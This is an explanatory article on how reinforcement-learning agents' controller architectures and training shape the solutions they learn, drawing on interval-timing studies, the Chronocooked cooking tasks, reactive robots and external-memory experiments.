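# How an agent's architecture and training shape the solution it learns

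## Controllers, memory and what counts as a solution

In machine learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment and improves with training. The environment may be a video game, a simulated robot body, or an on-screen task like those in psychology experiments. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as an image or a few sensor readings, and produces an action. The environment changes in response and returns a new observation and a reward, a number that scores what just happened. This loop repeats, often until the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time, which ends the episode.

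Agents that earn the same reward can work in different ways. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained two agents to reproduce a time interval. One counted inside its network, and the other kept time by moving its gaze along a fixed path. The two had different controllers, the part of an agent that turns observations, and any memory it has, into actions. The controller's architecture (how its units connect, and whether any information passes from one step to the next) and the training conditions both influence which solution an agent learns.

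### Policies and memory

A controller's policy, π, is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. A good policy has a high expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), so the discount alone favours the quicker route.

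A feedforward controller acts on the current observation o and nothing else:

a = π(o)

The same observation always brings the same action, or the same probabilities, whatever came before. A recurrent controller also has a hidden state h, a list of numbers that it passes to itself from one step to the next. In the form that Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, use,

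h′ = f(h, o), a = π(o, h)

Here f updates the memory and π reads it. The plain recurrent network does this with a single layer of units. Two popular refinements, the LSTM and the GRU, add learned gates that control how much of the old state each update keeps.

An attention-based controller keeps a record of past observations and at each step computes a weighted mix of them, with weights that depend on the current observation. A state-space controller such as Mamba updates its hidden state by a rule that is linear in that state, h′ = Ah + φ(o), so a computer can process all the steps of a recorded sequence in parallel during training.

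Memory helps when the current observation leaves out something the agent needs, a condition called partial observability. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a walk from an office to a printer. The agent leaves the office and enters one of two halls that look the same, but the printer is in a different direction from each. A deterministic memoryless rule, such as "in a hall, go east", never reaches the printer from one of the halls, so it takes infinitely many steps on average. The best memoryless policy chooses at random, going east with probability 2 − √2 (about 0.6) and west otherwise, and eventually reaches the printer. A controller with memory can do better still, because earlier actions and observations help it tell the halls apart.

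### What counts as a solution

A solution is the way a trained agent does its task. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe solutions at three levels: behaviour (the network's outputs, including under conditions that training did not cover), internal dynamics (how the hidden state changes over time) and weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They found that recurrent networks with nearly the same training error can differ at all three levels.

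A toy example can illustrate this without any training. MemoryChain is a standard memory test in which the agent sees a cue, +1 or −1, followed by several blank observations (zeros), and must then name the cue. It receives a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose training always uses four blanks, and consider three controllers, each with a hidden state that is a single number starting at zero.

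| Controller | Update | Answer | Hidden state after a cue of +1, then four blanks | Right after four blanks? | Right after five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | h′ = h + o | sign of h | +1, +1, +1, +1, +1 | yes | yes |
| B | h′ = −h + o | sign of h | +1, −1, +1, −1, +1 | yes | no |
| C | h′ = h − o | opposite sign of h | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | yes | yes |

All three controllers earn full reward in training. A and C give the same answer at every delay, and in both the hidden state takes a value and keeps it. They differ only in the signs of their input and output weights. B's hidden state instead changes sign at every step. It has the correct sign when the question comes in training, but with one more blank, B answers wrong every time.

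Networks can therefore have different weights without any harm, but a difference in their dynamics can go unnoticed until someone changes the test. This is why researchers use out-of-distribution tests, which run an agent under conditions that did not occur in training. Huang and colleagues, for instance, doubled the length of the trial or of the delay. Comparing weights also requires care. Renumbering a network's hidden units rearranges its weight matrix but changes nothing else, so any sensible measure of distance between two networks has to ignore the numbering.

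### Three kinds of training

Huang and colleagues trained their networks with supervised learning, giving them inputs paired with the correct outputs and adjusting the weights to reduce the error.

In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions without being told which are correct, and the learning algorithm makes those that led to a high return more likely. The reward shows only how the chosen action turned out, so the agent must sometimes try actions that look worse, in case they are better.

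Evolutionary search makes many slightly altered copies of the weights, runs each copy through the task, and shifts the weights towards the copies that scored well. It doesn't need a gradient, which measures how each weight affects the score. Li and colleagues used it alongside PPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning algorithm, to train recurrent controllers.

### How architecture changes what an agent learns

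An agent's architecture can affect the solution it learns in three ways. It limits which policies the controller can represent, makes some of those policies easier for training to reach, and, in reinforcement learning, changes the experience the agent learns from next.

In MemoryChain, the final observation is the same whichever cue appeared at the start. A feedforward controller therefore gives the same answer, or the same probabilities for each answer, in both cases. If the two cues are equally common, its expected reward is zero, and more training or more units cannot improve it. The controller could do better only if the final observation carried some trace of the cue.

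Limits of this kind also separate one sort of memory from another, though less sharply. The ideal memory for a partially observable task is the belief state: the probability of each possible state of the environment, given everything the agent has observed and done. Bayes' rule updates it. One moves the old probabilities along according to the environment's transition matrix T, multiplies them by the likelihood of the new observation, and rescales so that they sum to one. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, take logarithms and drop the rescaling, which gives

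w′ = log(T exp(w)) + log-likelihood of the new observation

A state-space controller can compute the second term because that term depends only on the observation. The first term is not linear in w, so a linear memory generally cannot reproduce the ideal memory.

One exception is when T only permutes the states, each leading to exactly one other. Then log(T exp(w)) equals Tw, and the linear memory is exact. Zhao and colleagues also consider environments that are mostly deterministic but depart from their usual course at random with a small probability of order ε. They construct a linear memory for these environments whose error rate in identifying the current state falls as ε log(1/ε), the same rate as the best nonlinear memory. Restricting the memory to linear updates therefore loses little accuracy when the environment is fairly predictable. If the transitions depend on the agent's actions,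 A must depend on them too.

**Ease of training.** Training may not find a policy even when the controller can represent it, and MemoryChain is an example. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) describe, as part of a different argument, a GRU unit that follows h′ = ½h + ½tanh(2h). This unit has two stable values, near +0.96 and −0.96. If it is given an input weight so that the cue pushes it to one side of zero, it will hold the cue indefinitely. A GRU can therefore solve MemoryChain at any delay. But the GRU agents that Wang and colleagues trained with PPO, for ten million steps at each delay, kept a perfect score only up to a delay of 128 steps.

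Their other trained memory was a linear recurrent unit, a close relative of the state-space models. At every step it multiplies each entry of its hidden state by a number with magnitude below one, so the trace of the cue must fade. With a factor of 0.999, about 60 per cent of the trace remains after 512 steps. In theory this makes it worse than the GRU at holding the cue, yet it still performed perfectly at delays of up to 512 steps. The GRU's problem was therefore evidently not a lack of capacity to hold one bit.

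Wang and colleagues also froze the recurrent part at its random initial values and trained only the layers around it. The frozen GRU matched the trained one at 128 steps, and the frozen linear unit reached 256. Across 18 settings of POPGym, a collection of partially observable games and control problems, the frozen linear unit scored 0.464 against 0.458 for the trained version, while the frozen GRU reached about 89 per cent of its trained counterpart's score. On these tasks, an agent therefore gets most of the benefit of a hidden state without training the recurrent part. This may not hold for every task, since Wang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at counting.

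There is also no fixed ranking of architectures. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) compares a GRU, a transformer (the standard attention-based network) and a state-space model as the memory of the same agent, each with a hidden state of 1,024 numbers. The agent did best with the GRU. This comparison is harder to interpret than MemoryChain, because nobody has shown that all three memories could represent an equally good policy. Still, the result is the opposite of MemoryChain's, which suggests that how easy an architecture is to train also depends on the task and the learning algorithm.

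In reinforcement learning, the policy's actions affect which observations it later trains on. A small early difference between two controllers can therefore lead them to collect different training data, which can make the difference larger. In supervised learning on a fixed dataset, two architectures train on the same examples.

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) tests how much it matters that an agent gathers its own data. The two agents in each pair had the same architecture and trained on the same data in the same order, but only the active agent played the game, and the passive agent learned from the record of that play. On most of the Atari games tested, the passive agent learned far less, even though the same data had been enough for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions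 in more than three quarters of states, on average over 57 games.

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to actions that the active agent rarely took. The passive network extrapolates to these actions, sometimes overestimates their value, and cannot correct the error by trying them. In a variant of the experiment, they copied a trained agent, froze the original, and continued training the copy on the original's play. The copy started with identical weights and near-optimal performance, but it quickly got worse in all but the easiest games.

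Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, found the same weakness in a newer kind of agent, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. Over 31 tasks, mostly in simulated robotics, passive agents, which learned from another agent's record, generally did worse than the active agent that had produced it. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The states along its path had been visited a median of 650 times in the training data, compared with 54.5 and 37 times for the two kinds of passive agent, which had entered parts of the maze that the data barely covered. When Chen and colleagues let a passive agent act for itself, interactions amounting to 6 per cent of its dataset were enough to recover the active agent's performance.

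Both studies show that an agent depends heavily on data it generates itself. Because the active and passive agents in each study shared an architecture, the experiments do not measure how much changing the controller alters those data. In the timing task, the controller clearly did alter them. The feedforward agent swept its gaze across the screen during the interval, while the recurrent agent kept its gaze near the centre, so the two trained on different streams of images.

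## Two controllers and two solutions to an interval-timing task

Interval timing means measuring how long something lasts, over seconds or fractions of a second, and acting on the result. Deverett and colleagues adapted an interval-timing test from experiments on humans and monkeys. They built the test in PsychLab, a simulated psychology laboratory where the agent looks at a screen and acts only by moving its gaze. Two flashes mark an interval, and the agent must then produce one of the same length.

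### The trial, the reward and the network

A trial begins when the agent looks at a cross in the centre of the screen. A "Go" target appears away from the centre, and after a short delay a red "Ready" cue flashes, followed later by a yellow "Set" cue. The time between the two flashes is the sample interval, tₛ. The agent must let the same amount of time pass after Set before its gaze lands on the Go target. The time from Set to landing is the production interval, tₚ. On each trial the program draws tₛ at random from ten values, from 10 to 100 frames in steps of 10 (167 to 1,667 milliseconds at 60 frames per second). An episode lasts for 50 trials or 300 seconds, whichever comes first.

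The agent earns a reward if

|tₚ − tₛ| < γₛ(α + βtₛ)

Here α is a basic tolerance, β makes the tolerance grow with the interval, and γₛ is a difficulty setting, unrelated to the discount γ, that the program tracks separately for each sample interval. Deverett and colleagues usually set α to 8 frames and β to zero, so long and short intervals had the same tolerance. Within an episode, γₛ fell from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0, one step each time the agent earned two rewards at that interval. The agent could therefore be off by just under 20 frames at first and just under 12 after that. This is generous for a 10-frame interval, but timing still matters, because an agent that ignored the sample and always waited 50 frames would earn rewards at only three of the ten intervals (40, 50 and 60) under either tolerance.

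The last value of γₛ cannot be right as printed. When γₛ is 0, the rule requires an error smaller than zero, which even a perfect reproduction doesn't achieve. The conference proceedings and the preprint of Deverett and colleagues give the same three values, so either the 0 is a misprint or the program treated exact matches in a way the formula omits. The discrepancy probably matters little, because Deverett and colleagues found similar results over a wide range of curriculum settings. The task is public, and Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2020) lists it as "ready_set_go", along with three other timing tasks.

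The two agents differed only in their controllers. In both, an image-processing network turned each frame into a list of numbers and passed it to a controller of 128 units, either an LSTM or a feedforward layer. The controller's output went to a policy network, which chose a small eye movement, and to a value network, which estimated the expected return from that point. Two hundred copies of the agent played at once and sent their experience to a central learner in stretches of 100 frames.

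A trial with the longest interval takes about 200 frames from the Ready cue to the response, so the cue and the reward never fall in the same stretch. To connect the two, the learner has to use its value estimate at the end of one stretch in place of the rewards that come later.

### How well each agent kept time

The LSTM agent reproduced all ten intervals almost perfectly. It also handled intervals it had never trained on, both between and beyond the trained values, so it had learned a general rule rather than a list of ten durations.

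The feedforward agent learned more slowly. Its production intervals still followed the sample intervals, which is surprising for a controller without memory, but they varied more, and the agent did worse on untrained intervals. It was also biased toward the mean, tending to wait too long after the shortest samples and not long enough after the longest.

Humans and monkeys show a similar bias, and psychologists explain it with a Bayesian model that Deverett and colleagues fitted to the feedforward agent. The model has three stages:

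1. The subject measures the sample interval with some error. The measurement tₘ follows a normal distribution around tₛ with standard deviation wₘtₛ.
2. It combines tₘ with its knowledge of which intervals occur in the task. The estimate tₑ is the average of the possible intervals, weighted by how probable each is given tₘ.
3. It produces an interval tₚ, again with some error, normally distributed around tₑ with standard deviation wₚtₑ.

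Averaging over all possible measurements then gives the probability of each production interval for a given sample interval. Fitting the model means finding the wₘ and wₚ that best match the data.

The bias comes from the second stage. Suppose wₘ is 0.2 and the measurement is 100 frames. The true interval could be 100, or it could be 90 or 80 measured too high, but it cannot be 110 because the task has no such interval. Weighing the ten possible intervals gives a best estimate of about 90. At the short end, the same reasoning raises the estimate.

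The model's curve roughly matched the agent's, including the bias at both ends. This is weak evidence that the network does anything like Bayesian estimation, because quite different settings of models in this family can produce nearly the same curve. Deverett and colleagues acknowledge this poor identifiability and claim only a qualitative match.

The model also assumes scalar variability, a regularity in human and animal timing: the spread of responses grows in proportion to the interval. To test for it, Deverett and colleagues fitted the standard deviation of the feedforward agent's production intervals with the curve

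standard deviation = a + b·tₛᶜ

and found a best value of 0.7 for c. Scalar variability requires c = 1 (and a = 0). A clock that counts ticks of independently varying length gives c = 0.5, because the variances of the ticks add up, and the standard deviation is the square root of the total. A value of 0.7 lies between the two, and Deverett and colleagues give no margin of error for it.

They describe the result as approximately scalar, but the constant a matters too. The spread axis of their plot is marked from 16 to 22 frames, while the sample intervals grow about tenfold. If the data cover roughly that range, the spread is larger than the interval at 10 frames and less than a quarter of it at 100. In a truly scalar clock, the ratio of spread to interval would stay the same.

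A conference reviewer of the paper by Deverett and colleagues raised a different concern, that a tolerance that grew with the interval could itself make the spread grow too. The published setting of β = 0 rules this out.

### A counter and a gaze path

To see how the LSTM agent kept time, Deverett and colleagues recorded its cell state, the part of an LSTM that carries information from step to step. They summarised the 128 units by their first principal component, the combination of units that varies most. This component rose steadily from Ready to Set, then fell back to its starting value over the same amount of time.

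This amounts to a counter that runs up and then down. If the counter rises by k per frame, it has risen by k·tₛ when the Set cue appears. If it then falls by k per frame, it takes another tₛ frames to return to its starting value. The rule "land on the target when the counter is back at the start" therefore works for any interval, including ones not seen in training. An LSTM is well suited to this because its gates can keep all of the old cell state and add the same amount at every step.

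The evidence for the counter is correlational, because Deverett and colleagues did not change the cell state mid-trial to see whether the response changed with it. The LSTM agent could also have used its gaze, along with the cell state, to time part of the trial. Between Ready and Set, it kept its gaze near the centre, so it must have measured the sample interval internally. After Set, however, its gaze moved steadily toward the target and arrived at the right moment, so gaze position also tracked elapsed time.

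The feedforward agent's gaze was in motion from the start, following a fixed path across the screen after Ready. When Set flashed, it left that path and followed another to the target. The longer the sample interval, the further the gaze travelled along the first path before leaving it.

A simplified version shows how this can work without memory. Imagine a screen with two rows, where the gaze starts at the left end of the lower row and the target is at the left end of the upper row. The agent follows three rules:

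- In the lower row, move one step right.
- When the Set cue is on the screen, move up.
- In the upper row, move one step left.

If Set comes after 40 frames, the gaze is 40 steps from the left edge. It moves up and reaches the target 41 frames after Set, well within the tolerance. Each rule depends only on the current image, but together the rules reproduce any interval that fits on the screen.

This only works if the current image is enough to determine how much time has passed or remains. The rows have to look different, since otherwise the same image would require a rightward step before Set and a leftward step after it. This may be why the real agent turned onto a separate path at Set instead of retracing its steps.

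The same dependence on position could explain why the feedforward agent was less precise. It draws each eye movement from a probability distribution, so its gaze sometimes runs ahead of or behind its usual schedule. An agent that estimates time only from its position cannot detect such an error, so the error carries through to its response.

Deverett and colleagues use the term autostigmergy for this strategy, in which the agent guides its later actions by the traces its earlier actions left in the environment, here the position of its gaze. They compare it to the way some rats time an interval by running through a fixed routine of movements.

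The reviewer who had asked about the tolerance also proposed testing the gaze account directly by forcing both agents to keep their gaze in a small box around the cross until Set. This should make the feedforward agent fail almost completely and leave the LSTM agent unaffected. Another reviewer pointed out that moving the fixation point would invalidate the learned path. The reviewers were satisfied with the replies from Deverett and colleagues, but the published paper reports neither test. The case for the gaze path therefore rests on the recordings, which show it in several separately trained agents, and on the feedforward controller having nowhere else to keep the information.

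### Memory and credit assignment

Memory and credit assignment could each help an agent learn to time. Memory carries information from the Ready cue to the response within a trial, and credit assignment is the part of training that determines which earlier actions led to a reward. Deverett and colleagues point out that the LSTM agent has both, while the feedforward agent has only credit assignment. They trained several variants that help separate the effects of memory and credit assignment.

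An LSTM with 8 units did about as well as the original 128-unit version, and a feedforward controller with 512 units did no better than one with 128. So the feedforward agent's imprecision didn't come from having too few units, and the LSTM's counter doesn't need many.

**Other recurrent controllers.** A plain recurrent network, a GRU and a relational memory core (a recurrent network whose memory slots exchange information by attention) all learned the task, so accurate timing doesn't depend on the LSTM's particular gates. However, the plain network and the relational memory core showed some bias in their production intervals.

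In one variant of the agent, the LSTM was frozen at its random initial weights while the rest of the network trained. This agent learned the task as well as the fully trained version, much like the frozen recurrent layers that Wang and colleagues tested on other memory tasks. A random LSTM's state still changes after a flash, and as long as it passes through distinguishable values, the trained layers can learn which value means it is time to respond. The agent needs a hidden state, but training doesn't have to shape it. Deverett and colleagues show only this agent's accuracy, so it is unclear whether its state rises and falls like a counter.

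In one variant, the learner computed its policy and value updates over chunks of 10 steps instead of 100, although gradients could still flow back through the LSTM over all 100. This barely affected the LSTM agent but severely impaired the feedforward agent.

The gaze path suggests why. The feedforward agent keeps time with a long series of movements, the first of which may come 200 frames before the reward. If each update looks only ten steps ahead, information about the reward has to pass back through about twenty successive value estimates to reach those first movements. The LSTM agent can keep its gaze still while its hidden state changes by itself, so much of what it still has to learn is when to make the final movements, shortly before the reward. On this reading, an agent with internal memory has an easier credit-assignment problem because it doesn't have to learn to keep time through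 its actions.

The formula in the paper's appendix sums the contributions of all ten chunks and divides by ten. Taken literally, this makes the learning signal ten times weaker without shortening its reach, which doesn't match the main text. If the program followed the formula, the feedforward agent may have failed because its updates were too weak. Testing this would require rerunning the experiment.

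### Oscillators as clocks

An oscillator is another kind of internal clock. Its state repeats in a cycle, so its position in the cycle gives the time, but only up to a whole number of cycles. If the period is four steps, the state is the same at steps 3, 7 and 11. Oscillators with different periods can together measure longer times. For example, one with a period of 7 steps and another with a period of 11 return to the same combination of states only every 77 steps.

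Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, found oscillations in an LSTM agent, whereas the 2019 study had found a counter. Their agent watched a video one frame at a time and had to mark a fixed interval repeatedly, for example by choosing the action "Interval" on every fourth frame and "Go" on the others. It received +1 for each correct mark and −1 for each wrong or missed one. The team trained separate agents for intervals of two, three, four and five frames.

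In the four-frame agent, most of the LSTM's 256 units oscillated with a period of four frames. The first principal component, which accounted for 56 per cent of the variation, had the same period. The units that most influenced the choice of "Interval" also oscillated most strongly, and they peaked on the frames where the agent had to respond.

The difference between the tasks explains much of the difference between the clocks. In the 2019 task, the interval changes from trial to trial and can last 100 frames, so the agent needs a quantity that keeps growing with time, or something equivalent. A single four-step cycle would not work. In the 2025 task, the interval never changes and the correct actions repeat every four frames, so any hidden state that produces them must contain something with that period.

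A counter that resets would produce similar oscillations. If it runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, a frequency analysis would find a peak at one cycle per four frames. With only four points per cycle, it is hard to tell a steady climb and reset from a smooth wave. The oscillations therefore don't show that the 2025 agent learned a fundamentally different mechanism from the 2019 one.

The task may not be the whole explanation. The 2019 study analysed the LSTM's cell state, which can grow from step to step, whereas Pednekar and colleagues analysed its hidden state, which stays between −1 and 1. The two groups also used different learning algorithms. Pednekar and colleagues cite an earlier agent whose recurrent units oscillated in some conditions of a task that required comparing two durations, where no fixed rhythm earns the reward. Nobody has yet trained the same agent on both tasks and analysed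 it in the same way.

A variant of the task with a delayed start showed that the clock did not run all the time. A red frame at an unpredictable point in the video signalled when to start marking intervals. Before the frame, the units that mattered most for the response oscillated weakly and at unrelated frequencies. Afterwards, they oscillated strongly, with a period close to the target interval.

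Pednekar and colleagues also tested whether the agent used the video to keep time. The trained agent earned the maximum of 5 points per episode on a blank video and 4.35 on a sequence of random frames, so it was keeping time internally. But new agents trained from the start on blank, constant or random video did not learn the task in the same number of iterations.

The original agent's weights solve the task on a blank video, so the architecture can represent a solution that training fails to find, as with the GRU on MemoryChain. Pednekar and colleagues suggest that the LSTM needs a coherent sequence of images to develop its clock, but they don't test how the images help.

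### Chronocooked: timing without a visible clock

The 2019 and 2025 studies each built their own task, which makes their agents hard to compare. Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Chronocooked*, offer a common set of tasks based on a cooking game. The agent moves around a small grid, takes an onion from a dispenser, puts it in an oven, waits for the soup to cook, and carries the soup to a delivery counter. The oven's timer is invisible. They compared three controllers:

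- a feedforward one, which they call a CNN after the convolutional network that processes the grid
- an LSTM
- a continuous-time recurrent network (CTRNN), whose units move gradually toward new values, somewhat as biological neurons do.

In the simplest task, the soup is ready after a fixed number of steps, called the target duration. The agent's observations don't change when the soup is ready. If the agent tries to take the soup too early, nothing happens. It receives a reward of 1 when it delivers the soup.

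An agent can earn the full reward here without timing anything, by trying the oven at every step. Early attempts aren't penalized, and the agent gets the soup at the earliest possible step, just as it would with perfect timing. Constant checking also works for every target duration, including ones the agent has never encountered. We therefore can't tell from the reward alone whether an agent keeps time.

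Pednekar and colleagues instead measure the "first oven check", the value of the oven's hidden timer when the agent starts the unbroken series of attempts that ends with it taking the soup. If the target is 9 steps and the agent waits 7 steps before trying at every step, its first oven check is 7. An agent that tries from the start scores 0. If the score is near the target, the agent's behaviour reflects the target duration, even though the reward did not require it. The table gives the averages, in steps.

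| Target duration | CNN | LSTM, 125 units | LSTM, 256 units | CTRNN, 125 units | CTRNN, 256 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 3.98 | 3.96 | 2.52 | 1.97 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 5.62 | 5.90 | 3.71 | 4.56 |
| 9 | 0.81 | 9.02 | 8.67 | 2.86 | 6.78 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 11.46 | 11.96 | 7.14 | 8.83 |
| 18 | 0.75 | 18.19 | 17.12 | 13.03 | 12.53 |
| 24 | 0.81 | 22.75 | 23.73 | 18.92 | 16.92 |

The CNN started checking almost immediately at every target. The LSTMs waited for nearly the whole interval, and the CTRNNs waited for much of it.

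The CNN has no memory, and every observation is the same while it stands at the oven, so it must try the oven with the same probability p at every step. Once the soup is ready, it loses (1 − p)/p steps on average: none if p is 1, one if p is 0.5, and nine if p is 0.1. Each lost step slightly reduces the discounted reward, so the best choice is to try every time. The CNN could also time the interval by walking a fixed route and coming back, but that would be harder to learn and would earn no more reward.

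A recurrent controller can give its actions different probabilities at different steps. Before the soup is ready, the reward favours neither waiting nor checking. The LSTMs learned to wait anyway, which is an example of inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. This may be because the successful attempt always happens at about the same point in the LSTM's internal sequence of states, so training strengthens the action there without spreading it to earlier steps. Because checking early was not a mistake, the CTRNNs' lower scores don't show that they were worse at timing.

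### When the reward depends on timing

Another Chronocooked task does require timing. The oven runs for either a short or a long duration, then shows that the soup is ready. The agent must take the soup to one of two counters depending on how long the oven ran, and constant checking doesn't help it choose.

Every CNN run learned to deliver soup, but only 8.3 per cent learned to tell the durations apart. Among the LSTM runs that learned to deliver soup, 100 per cent of those with 125 units and 97.9 per cent of those with 256 could also tell the durations apart. For the CTRNN, the figures were 75 per cent with 125 units and 93.8 per cent with 256. Most runs of the recurrent controllers with only 8 units did not learn to deliver soup, but all those that did could also tell the durations apart.

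Pednekar and colleagues attribute the feedforward agent's success in 2019 to temporal-difference learning, which trains value estimates on later value estimates. They contrast that success with the CNN's result and conclude that temporal-difference learning is not enough for the new task. But temporal-difference learning only affects how the weights change during training. Within a trial, the 2019 agent's only record of elapsed time was the position of its gaze.

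A more likely explanation is that Chronocooked gives the agent less room for an external clock. In PsychLab, the agent's gaze could take many positions on the screen, and the agent could respond directly from any of them. The Chronocooked grid has at most 15 cells, and the agent must return to the oven to collect the soup after either duration. By then, its position may no longer show how long the soup took.

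Pednekar and colleagues also used the task to compare the agents' timing with people's. They tested agents on durations between the short and long ones and looked for the point where the agent switched from one counter to the other. In the recurrent agents, this point stayed close to the geometric mean of the two durations, at most about 1.2 times that mean. For durations of 2 and 32 steps, the geometric mean is 8, so the switch would come by about step 10. In human experiments, the switching point is closer to the arithmetic mean, which would be 17 here, and reaches about 90 per cent of it. So the recurrent agents differ from people on this measure even though they have an internal clock. The feedforward agent of 2019 has no internal clock but shared people's bias toward the mean, so a resemblance to human timing is weak evidence about whether an agent's clock is internal.

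Chronocooked also has a version of the oven task in which the agent can take the soup out at any time but loses reward for doing so too early or too late. A light signals which of several target durations applies, and training adds the durations one by one. Which recurrent controller did better depended on how exact the timing had to be. When the agent only had to hit a window of time, 83 per cent of the CTRNN runs mastered all five durations, compared with 42 per cent of the LSTM runs. When it had to hit the exact step, no CTRNN run mastered even one duration, while 63 per cent of the LSTM runs got past the first.

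When the task accepted a check within a window of time, the CNN succeeded only at the shortest duration. That window opens as soon as the oven starts, so an agent can succeed by checking immediately, and the result isn't evidence of timing. On exact timing, the paper's main text mentions one successful CNN run, but according to its appendix, the CNN never got past the preliminary stage.

In the exact version, two runs of the smallest LSTM, with 8 units, also got further than any of the larger LSTMs, reaching the stage with five durations. To see how agents were timing, Pednekar and colleagues counted the different sequences of actions that each one used while the soup cooked. An agent that uses its movements as a clock should repeat the same few sequences, while one with an internal clock can vary them. The 8-unit LSTM used fewer sequences than the larger ones, which suggests that it was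 timing at least partly by moving. Two runs are not much evidence, and Pednekar and colleagues did not examine the internal workings of any of their networks. But if the result holds up, a recurrent controller doesn't guarantee an internal clock. An agent with a small hidden state may do better by keeping time with its movements, as the feedforward agent did with its gaze.

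## How an agent without internal memory uses the world as memory

The 2019 feedforward agent kept time with the position of its gaze, and an agent can store other kinds of information in a similar way. In MemoryChain, a feedforward controller can only guess the cue. Suppose we change the task so that the agent can move and see its position. It can step left after a cue of −1 and right after a cue of +1, stay there through the blanks, and then name the cue that matches its side. The controller still has no hidden state, but its current observation now includes the agent's position, which depends on the cue.

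An agent without internal memory can use external memory, which is information about the past that it can read from its surroundings or its own position. This requires an action whose effect lasts and stays visible to the agent.

### Reactive robots

Roboticists call an agent with a feedforward controller a reactive agent. Its main difficulty is aliasing, where two situations that call for different actions look the same. *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents* (Nolfi, 2002) describes how such an agent can get around aliasing through its own movements. It can avoid places where observations are ambiguous, or seek out views in which different situations look less alike. It can also behave so regularly that an observation carries extra information. For example, if a robot always circles a room clockwise and reaches a certain corner only after passing the door, the sight of that corner means the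 door is behind it.

A reactive agent can also rely on the combined effect of many small reactions. Nolfi's *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System* describes a Khepera, a small wheeled robot, that had to find a cylinder in a walled arena of 60 by 35 centimetres and stay close to it. Its infrared sensors gave largely overlapping readings near the cylinder and near a wall, so the two were hard to tell apart from a single reading.

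Evolutionary search, which favoured robots that spent more time near the cylinder, found a solution that never tells them apart. The controller connects the infrared sensors directly to the two wheel motors. The web page of Nolfi's laboratory, the Laboratorio di Robotica Autonoma e Vita Artificiale, sums up its behaviour in four rules:

- If the sensors detect nothing, move forward.
- If something is on the right, turn left.
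- If something is on the left, turn right.
- If something is in front, move backward.

When the robot turns left beside a wall, the wall is still on its right, so it keeps turning until it is clear of the wall and drives away. Beside the cylinder, a left turn soon produces a reading that triggers a right turn, which produces a reading that triggers another left turn, so the robot swings back and forth and stays near the cylinder. This behavior is an attractor, a set of states to which a system returns after a small disturbance. The attractor belongs to the robot and cylinder together, because it depends on how the robot's movements change its readings. It also depends on exactly how sharply the robot turns, because small differences add up and can carry the robot away from the cylinder.

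Every repetition of the experiment produced this kind of solution. Nothing records which object the robot met, so this isn't quite memory. The robot doesn't need a record, because the same rules lead it away from one object and keep it near the other. In simulation, reactive controllers have also solved an orientation task with inverted vision and an object-discrimination task, both of which seem to require internal state. These solutions also depend on how the agent's movements and observations affect each other over time, which a list of its responses to single images would not show.

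### Stigmergy and writable memory

In 1959 the biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term stigmergy to explain how termites coordinate their building without a plan or a leader. What one insect has built stimulates further work, by the same insect or others. Ants' pheromone trails are another example. *From Pheromones to Policies* (2025) models worms that choose among food patches and leave pheromones at them. In an idealised case, the pheromone levels follow the same equation as the choice probabilities in cross-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The group comes to prefer the better patches, although no worm remembers what it found.

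Members of a swarm use these traces to pass information to one another. Deverett and colleagues coined the term "autostigmergy" for the way their feedforward agent uses such traces to pass information to its later self.

In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) added one or more memory bits to the environment of a learner with no internal memory. The learner observes the bits, and its actions include setting a bit to 1 or clearing it to 0. Peshkin et al. compare this to tying a string around a finger, which changes what a person will see later so that they don't have to remember.

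In one test, the load-unload task, a cart starts at the unloading end of a row of five locations, drives to the loading end, and earns a reward when it returns. The cart can't see whether it is loaded, so each location in between looks the same on the way out and on the way back. A deterministic memoryless policy always goes the same way from a given location, so it can't make both journeys. A random policy can, and it does best by going left or right with equal probability at each of these locations. It then takes an average of 4² = 16 moves to cross the row and another 16 to return, compared with 8 for the direct round trip.

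One bit is enough to solve the problem. The cart drives right while the bit is 1, clears it at the loading end, and drives left while it is 0. Changing the bit takes one step, so the shortest possible trial has nine steps, and most training runs reached that length. An agent could instead write and move in the same step, but that would require a separate version of each movement for every setting of the memory, or 1,024 versions of each with ten bits.

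Learning when to write can be difficult. Peshkin and colleagues made a harder version of the task with a second loading location, where picking up a load led to a punishment. They compared two learning algorithms, SARSA and VAPS. SARSA, as they set it up, adjusted every choice in a trial towards the final outcome, so one wrong turn counted against all the good choices around it. VAPS adjusts a choice in proportion to

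(times the agent took the action) − (times its policy would lead us to expect)

If the agent meets an observation once and takes an action it chooses 90 per cent of the time, the difference is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. For an action it chooses 10 per cent of the time, the difference is 0.9, so the unusual choice gets nine times as much blame. VAPS consistently came close to the best policy on this task, but SARSA did not.

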